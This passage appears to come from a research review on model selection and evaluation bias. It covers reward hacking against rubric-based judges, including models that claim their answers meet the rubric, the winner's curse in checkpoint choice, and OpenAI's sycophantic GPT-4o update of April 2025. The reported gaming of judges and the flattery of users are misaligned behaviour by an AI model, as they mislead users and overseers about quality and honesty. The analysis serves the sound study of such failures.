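| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half the criteria hidden | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Hiding criteria slowed the decline, but stopping at the right time helped more. On science, the best checkpoint from the ordinary run scored 10 points above the late average with hidden criteria. Choosing it from 30 checkpoints took only 4.9 bits of information. The highest of 30 noisy scores slightly overstates how good that checkpoint is, but noise cannot explain a fall of more than 20 points on science by step 600.

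Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined the criteria that a model newly met according to its training judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, the share of these that all three members of an outside panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), models learned the crude exploit of claiming that their answers met the rubric. Answers that had scored 0.83 got 0.42 from a judge told not to give credit for such claims alone.

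### A held-back measure needs different blind spots

Mahmoud and colleagues found that, even with the stronger training judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges asked for an overall opinion preferred the model from before training. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included, so even a better judge using the same rubrics would have missed the decline.

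*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) shows how the choice of judge can distort a comparison between training and choosing. It compares one image from a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained by reinforcement learning with the best of 16 from the original, as picked by a vision-language model. People put the trained version 5.5 percentage points ahead. The lead was about twice as large when judged by an object detector similar to the training reward, and there was no lead when judged by a second vision-language model similar to the picker. That second model and the picker came from different model families, but both contained a Qwen3 language model, so using a judge from a different family doesn't guarantee that it will make different mistakes.

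### Why the winner looks better than it is

Choosing the model with the highest test score tends to overestimate how good that model is, even when the test is unbiased. Suppose 20 models are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is roughly the error of a 600-question test for a model that gets half the answers right. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen model's score would be about 3.7 points too high.

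With two scores, some of these equal models will also appear to offer different trade-offs. Rank them by honesty score, and suppose the errors in helpfulness are independent. The model in place k is on the Pareto front only if it has the highest helpfulness score of the first k, which has a probability of 1/k. The expected number on the front is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20 ≈ 3.6

The same reasoning extends to more objectives:

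| Equally good models | Winner's overstatement, in points | Apparent front with two scores | Apparent front with four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 11.0 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 27.9 |

With four objectives, random error makes more than half of 20 identical models look like distinct compromises. A company that offered users every undominated model could therefore be offering models whose scores differ only by chance. Random error overstates the number of distinct compromises less when the models' errors are correlated, as they are for neighbouring blends of the same specialists. This overstatement also favoured merging in the earlier comparison of thirteen merging rules with three data mixtures.

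Models usually do differ, and then choosing helps. If true quality and error are both normally distributed, a formula from Gao and colleagues gives the real share of the winner's lead as

variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of error)

If noise in the scores and true quality each have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best-scoring of 20 models leads the average by 5.3 points, of which 2.6 reflect better quality. If true quality's standard deviation is only 1 point, the lead is 4.2 points, of which 0.8 reflect better quality.

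### Fresh prompts and new training runs

The simplest way to correct the winner's inflated score is to test it again on new prompts. The lucky errors that helped it win don't carry over, so the new score is unbiased as long as it doesn't affect the choice. If a developer tests five equally good finalists on the new prompts and releases the highest scorer, that model's score is again too high, by about 2.3 points. Using four times as many prompts from the start halves the overstatement.

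*A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest's recommendation team follows this pattern for a system that balances how often people save posts against how often they view related ones. The team first uses recorded traffic to estimate a Pareto front of settings, then tries a few of those settings on live users for fresh evidence. The live results broadly agreed with the estimates.

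Choosing a training recipe, unlike choosing a finished model, also requires several runs with new seeds. Suppose 20 equally good recipes produce models whose true quality varies with the random seed, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best model would be about 3.7 points above average, and a developer who releases it keeps that gain, but rerunning its recipe with a new seed would, on average, lose all of it.

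Fixing the rules before seeing the results also helps. Bhatnagar chose the picker, the number of images and the main test on separate prompts before generating any test images. When people later checked newly drawn images, the trained model was 6.5 points ahead, close to the 5.5 in the first check.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic version of GPT-4o shows what can happen when the measures used to approve a model resemble those used to train it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

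To decide on the release, OpenAI used automated tests of skills and behaviour, safety tests, hands-on trials by experienced staff and an A/B test with a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the A/B test users seemed to like the model. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, training on those ratings encourages flattery, and a flattering model will also score well in an A/B test based on them. A larger A/B test would have reduced random error without correcting this bias.

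OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Their impressions were the closest thing OpenAI had to an independent measure, but it gave more weight to the positive results from users and released the update. The rollout finished on 25 April, and by 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began a full rollback the next day.

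OpenAI afterwards promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It did not say whether it would also train on the new tests. If it does, a good score on them will be weaker evidence that a model isn't sycophantic.

### When is a measure worth more outside training?

Keeping a measure out of training makes sense only if some candidates already do well on it. In the earlier example, where true quality and error both varied by 2 points, choosing among 20 models brought a real gain of 2.6 points. The developer should train on the score if that would make the model 10 points more honest, but should use it only to choose if one point of the gain would be real and nine would come from exploiting errors in the score. The score rises by ten points in both cases, so the developer needs another measure to tell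 them apart.

It rarely makes sense to keep a whole objective out of training. A developer can train on one measure of honesty and choose with another that has different weaknesses, such as new kinds of questions or people's judgements. Sometimes the better measure should be used in training. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, a medical model trained with a weak judge peaked at 0.293 on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, while one trained with a strong judge reached 0.316. Training with the strong judge therefore helped more than stopping the weak judge's training at its best point could have. The researchers still needed judges without a rubric to discover what the strong judge had missed.

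If only one measure exists, the odds formula gives a rough rule for whether to train on it. A test that honest models pass nine times as often as dishonest ones multiplies the odds that a passing model is honest by nine, provided the test stays out of training. If training on the test would make it useless, training is worthwhile only if it multiplies the odds of honesty by more than nine. If honest models pass only twice as often, training only has to more than double the odds. The case for keeping a test out of training is therefore strongest when the test is accurate but a model could easily learn to fool it, and weakest when almost every candidate is dishonest. If only 1% of models are honest, a model that passes the first test still has only an 8% chance of being honest.

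The training arrangement also affects how long a measure stays independent of training. If no specialist was trained on a sycophancy score, the developer can use it for one final choice among a few blends. If the developer instead merges the specialists repeatedly and uses the score each time to decide what they train on next, the score becomes part of training, even though no model receives it as a reward.
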